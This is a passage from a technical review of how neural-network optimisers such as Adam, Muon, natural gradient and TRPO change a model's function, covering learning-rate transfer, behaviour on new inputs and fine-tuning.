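Milsom and colleagues measured two small networks trained with Adam at a constant learning rate. One was a residual MLP trained on CIFAR-10, a fully connected network whose four hidden layers each add their output to their input. The other was a two-block transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

In the transformer, the function-space learning rates of all the parameters fell throughout training, except that of the input embedding, which rose. Milsom and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights of the later layers scramble the embedding's signal, so the embedding affects the outputs more once those layers have learned something. In the residual MLP, every rate fell at first, but the input and hidden layers' rates later rose again, while the output layer's levelled off.

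A constant learning rate for Adam therefore does not give a constant rate of change in function space. Adam's updates can shrink when gradients become noisier, and the outputs can become less sensitive to the weights. The measurement does not separate these two possible causes. The falling ratio that Benjamin and colleagues found under gradient descent is evidence that sensitivity can fall, at least when outputs are probabilities.

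Layers of the same type had similar rates. In the transformer, the second weight matrix of each feed-forward layer had the highest rate, about ten times that of the readout layer, which converts the final hidden representation into scores. Milsom and colleagues call this surprising because the readout layer acts directly on the outputs.

### Copying the rates to a larger model

The best learning rate usually changes when a model gets wider or deeper, and a search for the best rate on a very large model takes too much computation. Function-space learning rate matching (FLeRM) records the function-space rates of a small base model and sets the larger model's learning rates to reproduce them:

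η_ℓ = η₀ × (base model's rate for tensor ℓ) / (larger model's rate for tensor ℓ)

Here η₀ is the base model's learning rate, and both function-space rates are for an update with a learning rate of 1.

For the earlier hidden unit, with weights (1, 1) and input 1, raising either weight by 1 raises the output by 1. For its rescaled version, with weights (100, 0.01), raising the incoming weight by 1 raises the output by 0.01, and raising the outgoing weight by 1 raises it by 100. With η₀ = 0.1, FLeRM therefore gives the rescaled unit's incoming weight a learning rate of 10 and its outgoing weight 0.001. If every update raises its weight by its learning rate, as Muon's can, the weights become 110 and 0.011 and the output becomes 1.21, the same as for the original unit. With one learning rate for both weights, the rescaled unit's output was 11.01.

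A deeper model has blocks with no counterpart in the base model, so FLeRM divides each base block's rate among the blocks that replace it. If the deeper model has four times as many blocks, each gets a quarter of the base block's rate. Milsom and colleagues measured the rates on 40 batches at the start and kept the resulting learning rates for the whole run. Updating the learning rates every 100 steps gave very similar results.

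They compared FLeRM with ordinary Adam by sweeping the learning rate for each model size and checking whether the best value moved:

- **Width:** under ordinary training, the best learning rate shifted significantly as the models got wider. FLeRM removed the shift or greatly reduced it, and wide transformers also seemed to reach a lower loss.
- **Depth:** the results depended on the architecture. In transformers that normalise after adding each block's output, ordinary training became unstable at lower learning rates as depth grew, so deeper models did worse. FLeRM kept the point of instability almost fixed and greatly improved the deeper models. In transformers that normalise each block's output before adding it, the best learning rate did not depend on depth even without FLeRM.
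- **Initialisation scale:** in transformers of the latter kind, multiplying most weight matrices by a constant leaves the outputs unchanged, but an update of a given size then changes the outputs by a different amount. The loss varied widely with the scale of the starting weights under ordinary training, while under FLeRM the curves for all scales nearly coincided.
- **LoRA rank:** LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices, BA, to each large weight matrix, and the rank is the width of the thin ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, the best learning rate for B rose more than tenfold as the rank went from 2 to 32. FLeRM with the rank-2 model as its base removed most or all of this shift.

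The distribution of rates among layers also matters. When Milsom and colleagues gave all tensors equal rates instead of the recorded ones, the best learning rate still transferred, but the training loss was slightly worse. When they also made the embedding and readout rates shrink as depth grew, transfer across depth failed in one of the transformer types.

Except in the LoRA runs, the base models were only 128 units wide, and Milsom and colleagues judged the runs by training loss. The results support the matching principle but do not show how well FLeRM would work for training a model with billions of parameters from scratch.

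### Deriving the rates instead of measuring them

Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced μP (maximal update parameterisation), the best-known way to transfer learning rates across network widths. It scales the initial weights and learning rates with width so that hidden representations change by a similar amount at any width.

How much an update changes a layer's output depends on how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs. Suppose a unit sums n inputs of size about 1, and Adam changes each weight by η. The sum changes by about η√n if the signs of the weight changes are unrelated to the signs of the inputs, and by about ηn if they all match. μP is based on the assumption that the change grows in proportion to n, so it divides the hidden layers' learning rate under Adam by n. Increasing the width from 128 to 16,384 then lowers the rate by a factor of 128, compared with about 11 if the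 change grew as √n.

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, tested this on transformers with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They measured the exponent a for which a layer's output grows as nᵃ, where n is the number of inputs, given the sizes of the weights and inputs. An exponent of 0.5 means no alignment, and 1 means full alignment. In a model with 1.9 billion parameters trained by Adam, the exponent started at 0.5 and never rose above 0.8 in the feed-forward layers. Under μP, the readout layer's exponent exceeded 0.9 early on but was much lower for most of training. For 4,096 inputs, an exponent of 0.8 gives a factor of 776, compared with 4,096 for full alignment.

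This measurement tests μP's assumption only indirectly, because it uses the whole weight matrix and the assumption concerns the updates. Everett and colleagues note that individual updates may be highly aligned even when their sum is not. The learning rates also fit full alignment better. With per-layer rates derived by assuming full alignment, the best base learning rate for Adam hardly changed with width (under μP, it varied as the width to the power −0.06). With rates derived by assuming no alignment, the power was between −0.58 and −0.69 for μP and two other parameterisations. However, when Adam's updates were scaled to the size of the weights, the rates derived by assuming no alignment worked better.

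μP makes a further assumption, that changes in the last hidden layer line up with the readout layer's starting weights. If this were true, wide networks in the standard parameterisation could not learn features at any stable learning rate. Everett and colleagues dropped the assumption and derived separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden and readout layers in the standard parameterisation. After tuning one constant per layer type at small scale, they found that the standard version with 15.3 billion parameters outperformed the μP version with 26.8 billion.

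*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which proposed tuning small models and using μP to transfer the settings to larger ones, found that μP performed better on a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Everett and colleagues attribute this result to an uneven comparison, in which only the μP model had per-layer learning rates and tuned constants.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) also finds that μP can transfer learning rates even though its alignment assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. It attributes much of the successful transfer to independent weight decay, whose strength does not scale with the learning rate. This kind of weight decay seems to control relative update sizes more tightly later in training. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves transfer for linear networks of any depth and also observes it in small ReLU networks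 trained with Adam.

Transfer can still fail unexpectedly. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best Adam learning rate for a two-layer network under μP approached 0.1 as the width grew, then jumped at a width of 8,192. Dividing the second layer's rate by 50 produced a single clear optimum and a lower loss. A plausible reason for the jump is that the network has two ways of lowering the loss, each with its own best learning rate, and a different one dominates at large widths.

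A third approach uses the modular norm. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) introduces Modula, a software library for building networks from modules with known bounds on how much their outputs can change. The library combines these bounds into one for the whole network and scales each update accordingly. The bound for a linear layer holds only while the layer's weights stay within a spectral-norm limit. Users must choose a "mass" for each parameter tensor. Milsom and colleagues compare this mass to the tensor's function-space learning rate at the first step.

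| Method | What sets each layer's step | Main assumption | What the user provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP | A formula in the width | A wide network near its random start, with aligned updates | Settings tuned on a small model |
| Modular norm | A bound on the output change | Weights within a spectral-norm limit | A mass for each tensor, and a network built from the library's modules |
| FLeRM | The measured output change | Small steps and Kronecker-structured covariances | A small base model that has already been trained |

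### Trust regions in reinforcement learning

Limiting output changes is more important in reinforcement learning. The network being trained, called a policy, assigns probabilities to actions, and its training data come from the actions it takes. If an update changes the policy too much, the data already collected become a poor guide to the new policy, which may then collect worse data.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, began with a guarantee. They estimate the expected reward of a new policy from the old policy's data, ignoring the change in which situations arise. The true reward is then at least this estimate minus C times the largest KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities in any situation, where

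C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

γ is the discount factor applied to future rewards at each time step, and ε is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the old policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600. A KL divergence of 0.01 then gives a penalty of 396, while the estimated gain can never exceed 100, so improvement is guaranteed only for tiny steps.

Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence per update, which they set to 0.01. For a choice between two actions at even odds, this allows one probability to rise from 50 to about 57 per cent. TRPO first finds the natural-gradient direction s = F⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the estimated reward, using the conjugate gradient method so that it never stores F. It then sets the step length to

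β = √(2δ / sᵀFs)

where δ is the limit. This is the longest step that the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence allows. Finally, TRPO shortens the step until the actual KL divergence is within the limit and the estimated reward improves. Without this check, Schulman and colleagues found, an occasional large step ruined the policy.

The method differs from ordinary natural gradient in how it sets the step length. With a fixed learning rate η, the KL divergence of a step is about ½η² gᵀF⁻¹g, so doubling the gradient quadruples the KL divergence. In the two-parameter example, an average KL limit of 0.01 would let the output vector move 0.2 per step, so reaching the targets along the straight path of length 3.16 would take 16 steps instead of one.

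Schulman and colleagues compared the two rules on simulated robots, with policies of 364 to 8,206 parameters and five runs per method. Natural gradient with a fixed, tuned step size did well on the two easier problems, balancing a pole and swimming, but did not learn to hop or walk forward. TRPO learned all four tasks. It beat earlier methods on only some Atari games, with one run per game.

The comparison supports limiting the output change directly instead of using a fixed penalty as HCGD does, but later methods returned to simpler rules. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces the KL limit with a penalty or clipping. Clipping discourages the ratio of new to old action probabilities from moving far from 1.

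### How direct the path is

Limits on each step do not determine the path over a whole run. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, measured how direct that path is, using a network's hidden representation instead of its outputs. At each checkpoint, Krishnagopal computed the covariance matrix of a hidden layer's activations on fixed examples, scaled it to have trace 1, and measured the distance between successive matrices. The sum of these distances divided by the distance between the first and last matrices is 1 for a perfectly direct path.

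The optimiser comparison trained a network with layers of 6, 16, 8 and 4 units on a four-class problem. All the methods could move the weights only within the same random 24-dimensional subspace, and each run stopped at 72 per cent validation accuracy. The table gives averages over 30 random seeds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Representation natural gradient is Krishnagopal's own method, which replaces the Fisher matrix with one that measures movement of the hidden representation.

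| Method | Path length ÷ direct distance | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Representation natural gradient | 1.90 ± 0.10 | 66 |
| Natural gradient | 1.99 ± 0.16 | 32 |
| Gradient descent | 2.08 ± 0.14 | 62 |
| Adam | 2.66 ± 0.21 | 47 |

Adam took the least direct route. The intervals for natural gradient and gradient descent overlap, so the study does not show that natural gradient takes a more direct route than gradient descent. The study also does not test the theory's prediction of straight paths to the targets, because that prediction is about outputs, and a 24-dimensional subspace cannot produce every output change.

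The ratio also depends heavily on the task and the length of training. In a separate test that ran for 120 updates regardless of accuracy, natural gradient's ratio was 3.52. Networks trained with Adam to detect whether an odd or even number of relevant inputs were positive had a ratio of 1.01 with one relevant input and 4.18 with four. This gap is much larger than the one between the optimisers.

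A direct path is not necessarily fast. Representation natural gradient had the most direct path but needed the most steps. The two-parameter example is a more extreme case in function space. Gradient descent at η = 0.25 removes the shared error in one step and then the contrasting error, so its output path is 1.34 times the direct distance. At η = 0.495 the shared error changes sign at every step and the path is about 89 times the direct distance, but the error takes half as many steps to shrink tenfold.

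## Inputs outside the training set: how optimisers with equal training loss differ

An optimiser receives gradients only from training examples, but its weight updates also change the model's outputs on other inputs. Two optimisers can therefore reach the same training loss but produce different functions.

### The kernel block that links new inputs to training inputs

A gradient-descent step changes the output on a new input x by about −η K(x, X) r, where η is the learning rate, r is the vector of training errors, and K(x, X) is the block of kernel values between x and the training inputs. This block equals J(x) Jᵀ, where J(x) is the gradient of the output on x with respect to the parameters, written as a row, and J stacks the same rows for the training inputs. A preconditioner P changes the block to J(x) P Jᵀ and the training kernel to J P Jᵀ, which determines how fast the training error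 shrinks. Two preconditioners can give the same training kernel but different values of J(x) P Jᵀ, so they can reduce the training error at the same rate while changing the output on x differently.

In the two-parameter example, the block for the new input (1, 0) is (1.1, 0.9) under gradient descent, so a positive residual on either training example lowers the new output. Under natural gradient, the block is (2.75, −2.25), so a positive residual on the second example raises the new output.

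At equal training loss, the two optimisers give different predictions for (1, 0). After gradient descent's first step, the loss is 0.98 and the prediction is −1.05. When natural gradient reaches the same loss, it has removed 56 per cent of every part of the error, and its prediction is −3.34.

### What each optimiser converges to

If training continues to zero loss, both methods predict −6. They end at the same function whenever the kernel is fixed, because every step of either method has the form Jᵀc for some vector c. If J stays constant and its rows are linearly independent, only one total weight change of that form fits the targets, and it gives the kernel-regression solution.

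Layerwise methods take steps of a different form. For example, a linear model with two weights can fit a single training example, with input (2, 1) and target 5, using many different weight settings. The table shows the final weights under three update rules when both weights start at zero and the steps are small. The block-diagonal method treats each weight as its own layer.

| Method | Final weights | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
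|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, exact natural gradient | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Block-diagonal natural gradient | (1.25, 2.5) | 5 | −1.25 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 | 0 |

Karakida and Osawa show that, of the solutions that fit the training data, each of their methods reaches the one closest to the starting weights, with distance measured by that method's approximate Fisher matrix. In the example, gradient descent minimises θ₁² + θ₂² and the block-diagonal method minimises 4θ₁² + θ₂².

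They also derive the resulting predictions. For a network with m layers, the block-diagonal method gives

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + (1/m) Σ_l K_l(x, X) K_l⁻¹ (y − f_0(X))

where K_l is the part of the kernel that comes from layer l. This is the average of the predictions that m separate networks would make if each trained only one layer. In the example, the first weight alone would predict 2.5 for (1, −1) and the second alone −5, and their average is −1.25.

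Karakida and Osawa used such formulas to compute test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for three-layer ReLU networks, with 10,000 training images and ten random initialisations. The approximations gave different but comparable accuracies, and no approximation was generally best.

In classification with cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling as the correct scores grow, so training has no finite endpoint, and the optimiser influences the direction in which the weights grow. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c > 0. They prove that Adam without its constant ε, under a decaying learning rate, tends to maximise the margin (the gap by which the correct answer wins) relative to the largest absolute weight. Earlier work showed that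 gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weight vector. For a linear classifier trained on the single input (2, 1) with a positive label, this version of Adam favours weights along (1, 1), while gradient descent favours weights along (2, 1).

Because of differences like these, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the solutions they tend to reach, not only for their speed.

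### Disagreement between trained forecasters

Optimisers are harder to compare because two runs of the same optimiser also end at different functions, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the data. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, separated this variation from the effect of the optimiser. They trained fully connected, convolutional, recurrent (LSTM) and transformer networks to forecast the next day's volatility (the size of the price swings) of S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days. They trained each type of network separately with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each of the twelve combinations, and then ran each combination with 13 random seeds.

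The test errors were nearly equal. The mean normalised squared error ranged from 0.575 to 0.591, ordinary linear regression scored 0.575, and only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differed significantly.

Cortesi and colleagues compared the functions by taking the root-mean-square difference between two models' predictions on 564,795 held-out observations. They divided the average difference between runs of two optimisers by the average difference between runs of the same optimiser. A ratio of 1 means that changing the optimiser changes the predictions no more than changing the seed does. The ratio for Adam and Muon was 2.08 in the fully connected network, 1.39 in the LSTM, 1.38 in the convolutional network and 1.13 in the transformer.

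For Adam against SGD in the LSTM, the ratio was 1.16 (95 per cent interval 0.92 to 1.46), so the difference is unclear. A stricter ratio divides by the figure for the less reproducible optimiser instead of the average. By that measure, the transformer's Adam–Muon difference also becomes unclear (1.08, interval 0.89 to 1.31), and only four of the twelve comparisons stay clearly above 1.

A second experiment gave the optimisers the same starting weights and data order, with three sets of starting weights per architecture. The stricter ratio was now between 1.3 and 7.8 in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and the exception was again Adam against Muon in the transformer, at 1.01. Predictions from models trained with different optimisers differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent.

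The largest ratio, 7.8, is for Adam against Muon in the fully connected network, and it is high mostly because the denominator is smaller than in the first experiment. The two optimisers' predictions were 0.055 apart, almost the same as before (0.054), but the larger same-optimiser difference fell from 0.040 to 0.007, plausibly because every run now saw the data in the same order. The first experiment's ratios are the better guide for someone who retrains a model from scratch.

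The experiments also vary the tuned settings along with the optimiser. In the fully connected network, weight decay was 0.01 for Adam and 0.91 for Muon. The convolutional network trained for 7 epochs with SGD and 50 with the others. Changing only the learning rate can matter about as much as changing the optimiser. When Cortesi and colleagues continued a fully connected SGD run for 20 epochs at a tenth of its learning rate, its predictions ended 0.055 away from those of a control run that kept the old rate. Switching from SGD to Adam had moved them by 0.059. The largest Hessian eigenvalue also rose to about 85 at the lower rate, against 29 in the control, as one would expect if the original learning rate had been limiting it.

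Two fully connected networks produced stock portfolios with nearly equal risk-adjusted returns (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411), but because of the disagreements, one portfolio replaced 16.3 per cent of its holdings each day and the other 10.5 per cent.

### Muon's features and the loss of simplicity bias

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about the functions that Muon finds. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text. They gave each optimiser the same training budget and tuned its learning rate separately.

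The first tests used damaged inputs, such as blurred or noisy photographs and text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD did slightly better with the ResNet on two of the four families of image damage. The vision networks were then frozen, and a new linear classifier was trained on their features to recognise satellite images, foods, flowers and cars. Muon's features matched or beat those of the other optimisers in all eight cases. The GPT-2 models trained with Muon also predicted held-out text better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions.

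Ruan and colleagues connect these results to the effective rank of the hidden states, which measures how many directions the features spread over. The average effective rank across the vision transformer's layers was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* reports the opposite tendency in small tasks. Its theory covers linear networks trained with a simplified Muon that uses exact orthogonalisation and no momentum. Gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions because it learns the strongest directions first, whereas simplified Muon learns all components of the target at once and at the same speed.

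The routing task in *To Use or not to Use Muon* tests how the choice of optimiser affects outputs on new inputs. A network must map four numbers to four fixed vectors. The numbers can be given in any of seven encodings and the vectors produced by any of seven output layers, but training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations. All the combinations share one hidden layer, so a network that learns the common rule should also give correct answers on the other 35. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training combinations perfectly, but only SGD gave correct answers on the rest. The hidden layer trained with SGD had a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs, while the one trained with simplified Muon had a much higher rank.

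A small transformer trained with full Muon had a similar problem. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but did poorly at counting in steps of −2, which it had not been trained on. The version trained with SGD could count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2.

Both studies found that Muon spreads what it learns over more directions, but they differ on whether this helps. Ruan and colleagues trained a new classifier or fine-tuned the whole model before testing transfer, so training on the new task could select whichever directions were useful. The routing and counting tests allowed no further training, so the network had to have learned the shared rule already. Extra directions can help when the model is trained further on the new task and hurt when it is not.

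Even within one task, the better optimiser can depend on the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* also describes images of handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position indicated the label. SGD did better than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel was dim in training, but Muon did better when it was bright, because the pixel was then the strongest feature and SGD learned it first.

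Neither study settles how Muon compares with Adam at equal training loss. The small-task experiments mostly compare Muon with SGD, which trains GPT-style models poorly. Ruan and colleagues matched the training budget rather than the training loss, so part of Muon's advantage may be that it fitted the training data better. They prove that Muon reaches a larger average margin than Adam at any matched loss, but only for a one-layer linear classifier in which related classes share part of their input.

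### Muon after fine-tuning

The two positions conflict more directly in studies of fine-tuned language models. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2 small with Muon and with AdamW. Muon reached a lower held-out loss (2.974 against 3.010) and also did better on mathematics problems before any fine-tuning (3.200 against 3.510). After fine-tuning on mathematics, that advantage could disappear. Based on a synthetic experiment, they suggest that Muon tends to memorise examples when it should be learning patterns, which matters most when there is little fine-tuning data.

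The largest comparison is by Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They pretrained nearly 600 language models with 30 to 600 million parameters, on up to 154 billion tokens, and did 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Because fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows, they judged each pretrained model by the best trade-offs it achieved between loss on the new task and loss on the original text.

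Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every data budget. After fine-tuning on mathematical questions, the 60-million-parameter models were also better with Muon when pretraining used 2.4 billion tokens, or 40 per parameter, but AdamW was better at larger budgets. The crossover came at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter models and at 10 for the 600-million-parameter models.

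By this trend, the GPT-2 models of Ruan and colleagues should be near or past the crossover, because they were trained on at least twice the Chinchilla ratio, a standard budget of about 20 tokens per parameter. Yet Muon still came out ahead. Differences in measurement explain some of this, since Ruan and colleagues measured only performance on the new task, not forgetting, and the crossover depends on the fine-tuning dataset. But they also fine-tuned every model with Adam, which makes the conflict harder to explain. Liu and colleagues found that models forget less when fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining, so using Adam should have put Muon at a disadvantage.

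The two groups also define a safe prediction differently. Ruan and colleagues subtract the highest wrong score from the correct one. Li and colleagues use the margin-to-spread ratio, which subtracts the average wrong score from the correct one and divides the result by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the correct score is 4 and the wrong ones are 1 and −1, the first measure is 3 and the second is 4. Doubling all the scores doubles the first measure and leaves the second unchanged, so an optimiser that produces larger scores can rank higher than another on the first measure but lower on the second.

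In Li and colleagues' language models, Muon had the higher margin-to-spread ratio at small data budgets and AdamW did at large ones, as in the results after fine-tuning. Their theorem, which compares Muon with gradient descent rather than AdamW, reproduces the trend in a single matrix that stores random pairs of vectors. After one step from a zero matrix, gradient descent's ratio divided by that of exactly orthogonalised Muon rises towards 3π/8, or about 1.18, as the number of pairs per dimension grows.

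### Spillover in language-model post-training

The block that links new inputs to training inputs also describes how rewarding a language model's answer to one prompt changes its answers to others. This is a problem in post-training, the stage that adapts a pretrained model to follow instructions or solve problems. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

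Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes this spillover with the empirical NTK. Suppose the model sampled a token after some text c′ and received reward r̂, which includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. To first order, one gradient step changes the raw scores after another text c by

η r̂ K(c, c′) d

where d has one entry per vocabulary token and equals 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities. The block K(c, c′) has a row and a column for every token. The full formula averages over prompts and sampled answers, adds up the tokens of each answer and converts scores to log-probabilities.

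The block splits into two parts because the model computes its scores as Wφ(c), where φ(c) is the final hidden representation and the matrix W is the classifier:

K(c, c′) = (φ(c) · φ(c′)) I + W (∂φ(c)/∂θ) (∂φ(c′)/∂θ)ᵀ Wᵀ

The first term, the representation part, comes from training W. The second, the gradient part, comes from training all the earlier weights θ.

The representation part spreads a reward to other prompts largely regardless of their content. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no" and gives each a probability of one half. It answers "yes" to "Is Paris in France?" and receives a reward of 1, so d is (0.5, −0.5). If the final representations of this prompt and of "Is Paris in Spain?" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, the representation part raises the score for "yes" by 0.5η on the first prompt and by 0.3η on the second. Tomihari proves that whenever such dot products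 are not negative, a positive reward makes this part raise the sampled token's score the most, whatever the other prompt is. Because the model sampled that token from its own distribution, the update tends to reinforce the model's existing preferences.

Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between representations of different prompts and answers. It averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B (minimum 0.25) and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (minimum 0.04), so the condition held for the samples measured. During reinforcement learning on Pythia-2.8B, the distribution of the first generated token became steadily more concentrated and sampled answers became less diverse. Average entropy was lower after one epoch of training on high-reward data (1.52) than on low-reward data (2.44).

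The measurements fit the explanation but do not test it directly, because the main experiments did not compute the kernel entries. How much of the spillover came from each part is therefore unknown. Higher confidence could also arise without spillover, since rewarding sampled answers makes those answers more likely.

Tomihari expected the gradient part, which depends on W, to distinguish prompts better. The classifier moved towards its final value faster than any other group of weights. Training the classifier alone before the usual reinforcement learning gave a larger early gain in reward, but most of that gain appeared only after the other weights started to train.

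For a plain gradient step, spillover between two answers is symmetric, because the dot product of their gradients is the same in either order. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives this for models that handle both images and text. If learning a new answer damages an old one, relearning the old one would damage the new one equally. This symmetry does not hold for Adam, just as it did not hold for the sign descent kernel.

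The formula describes one step, so predicting a whole run also requires knowing how the kernel changes. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that the kernel stays constant, which turns fine-tuning into kernel regression. Earlier tests by Malladi and colleagues support this assumption for some short classification tasks but not all. Predicting spillover may require only the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. Ren and Sutherland found in 2024 that this holds while a language model is fine-tuned, even though the kernel itself can change.

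### Whether faster fitting costs accuracy on new data

Fast methods also fit label noise quickly, as natural gradient did in the two-parameter example. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, approaches this through stability, which asks how much the final function would change if one training example were different. Let Δ_t be the distance between the two functions after t steps, with the same random choices in both runs. If every step satisfies

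Δ_{t+1} ≤ a_t Δ_t + b_t

then unrolling the inequality bounds the final distance. A small bound guarantees a small average gap between training loss and loss on new data. If b_t is always 0.01 and a_t is 0.9, for example, the distance never exceeds 0.1. If a_t is 1, the bound reaches 10 after 1,000 steps.

Suppose one training target changes slightly in a fixed-kernel model. At each step, natural gradient multiplies the existing difference between the outputs of the models trained with the old and new targets by a_t = 1 − η, and adds a share η of the difference between the targets. Gradient descent does both more slowly along the weak directions. The two effects balance at the end of training, where both methods reach the same function and are equally sensitive to the change. Before then, gradient descent is less sensitive along the weak directions.

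Whether that helps depends on what those directions contain. In the two-parameter example, when the training loss is 0.98, gradient descent predicts −1.05 for the input (1, 0) and natural gradient predicts −3.34. If the targets (−3, −1) are accurate, the right answer is −6 and natural gradient's prediction is closer. If the true targets are (−2, −2) and the contrasting part is noise, the right answer is −1 and gradient descent's prediction is almost exact.

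An optimiser that makes training less stable does not necessarily produce a less accurate model. Katende proves that some models fit their training data perfectly and predict new data well, even though replacing one training example can change individual predictions too much for stability to give a useful bound.

On data like the training data, the faster methods mostly do better. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compares AdamW with NorMuon, a Muon variant that also rescales the update for each neuron, on a 125-million-parameter language model. NorMuon's validation loss averaged 3.300 over three seeds, against 3.350 for AdamW, and was lower for every seed. In the regression tests of Best McKay and colleagues, Gauss–Newton also had a much smaller error on a finer grid than the training points, but the targets contained no noise.

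Language-model pretraining is a favourable case because most of the text is new to the model when it arrives, so fitting it faster is nearly the same as getting better at predicting unseen text from the same sources. The clearest drawbacks appear when the data change, as in the unseen routing combinations and the fine-tuning runs at large data budgets. In those fine-tuning runs, the optimiser with the lower pretraining loss gave the worse starting point.
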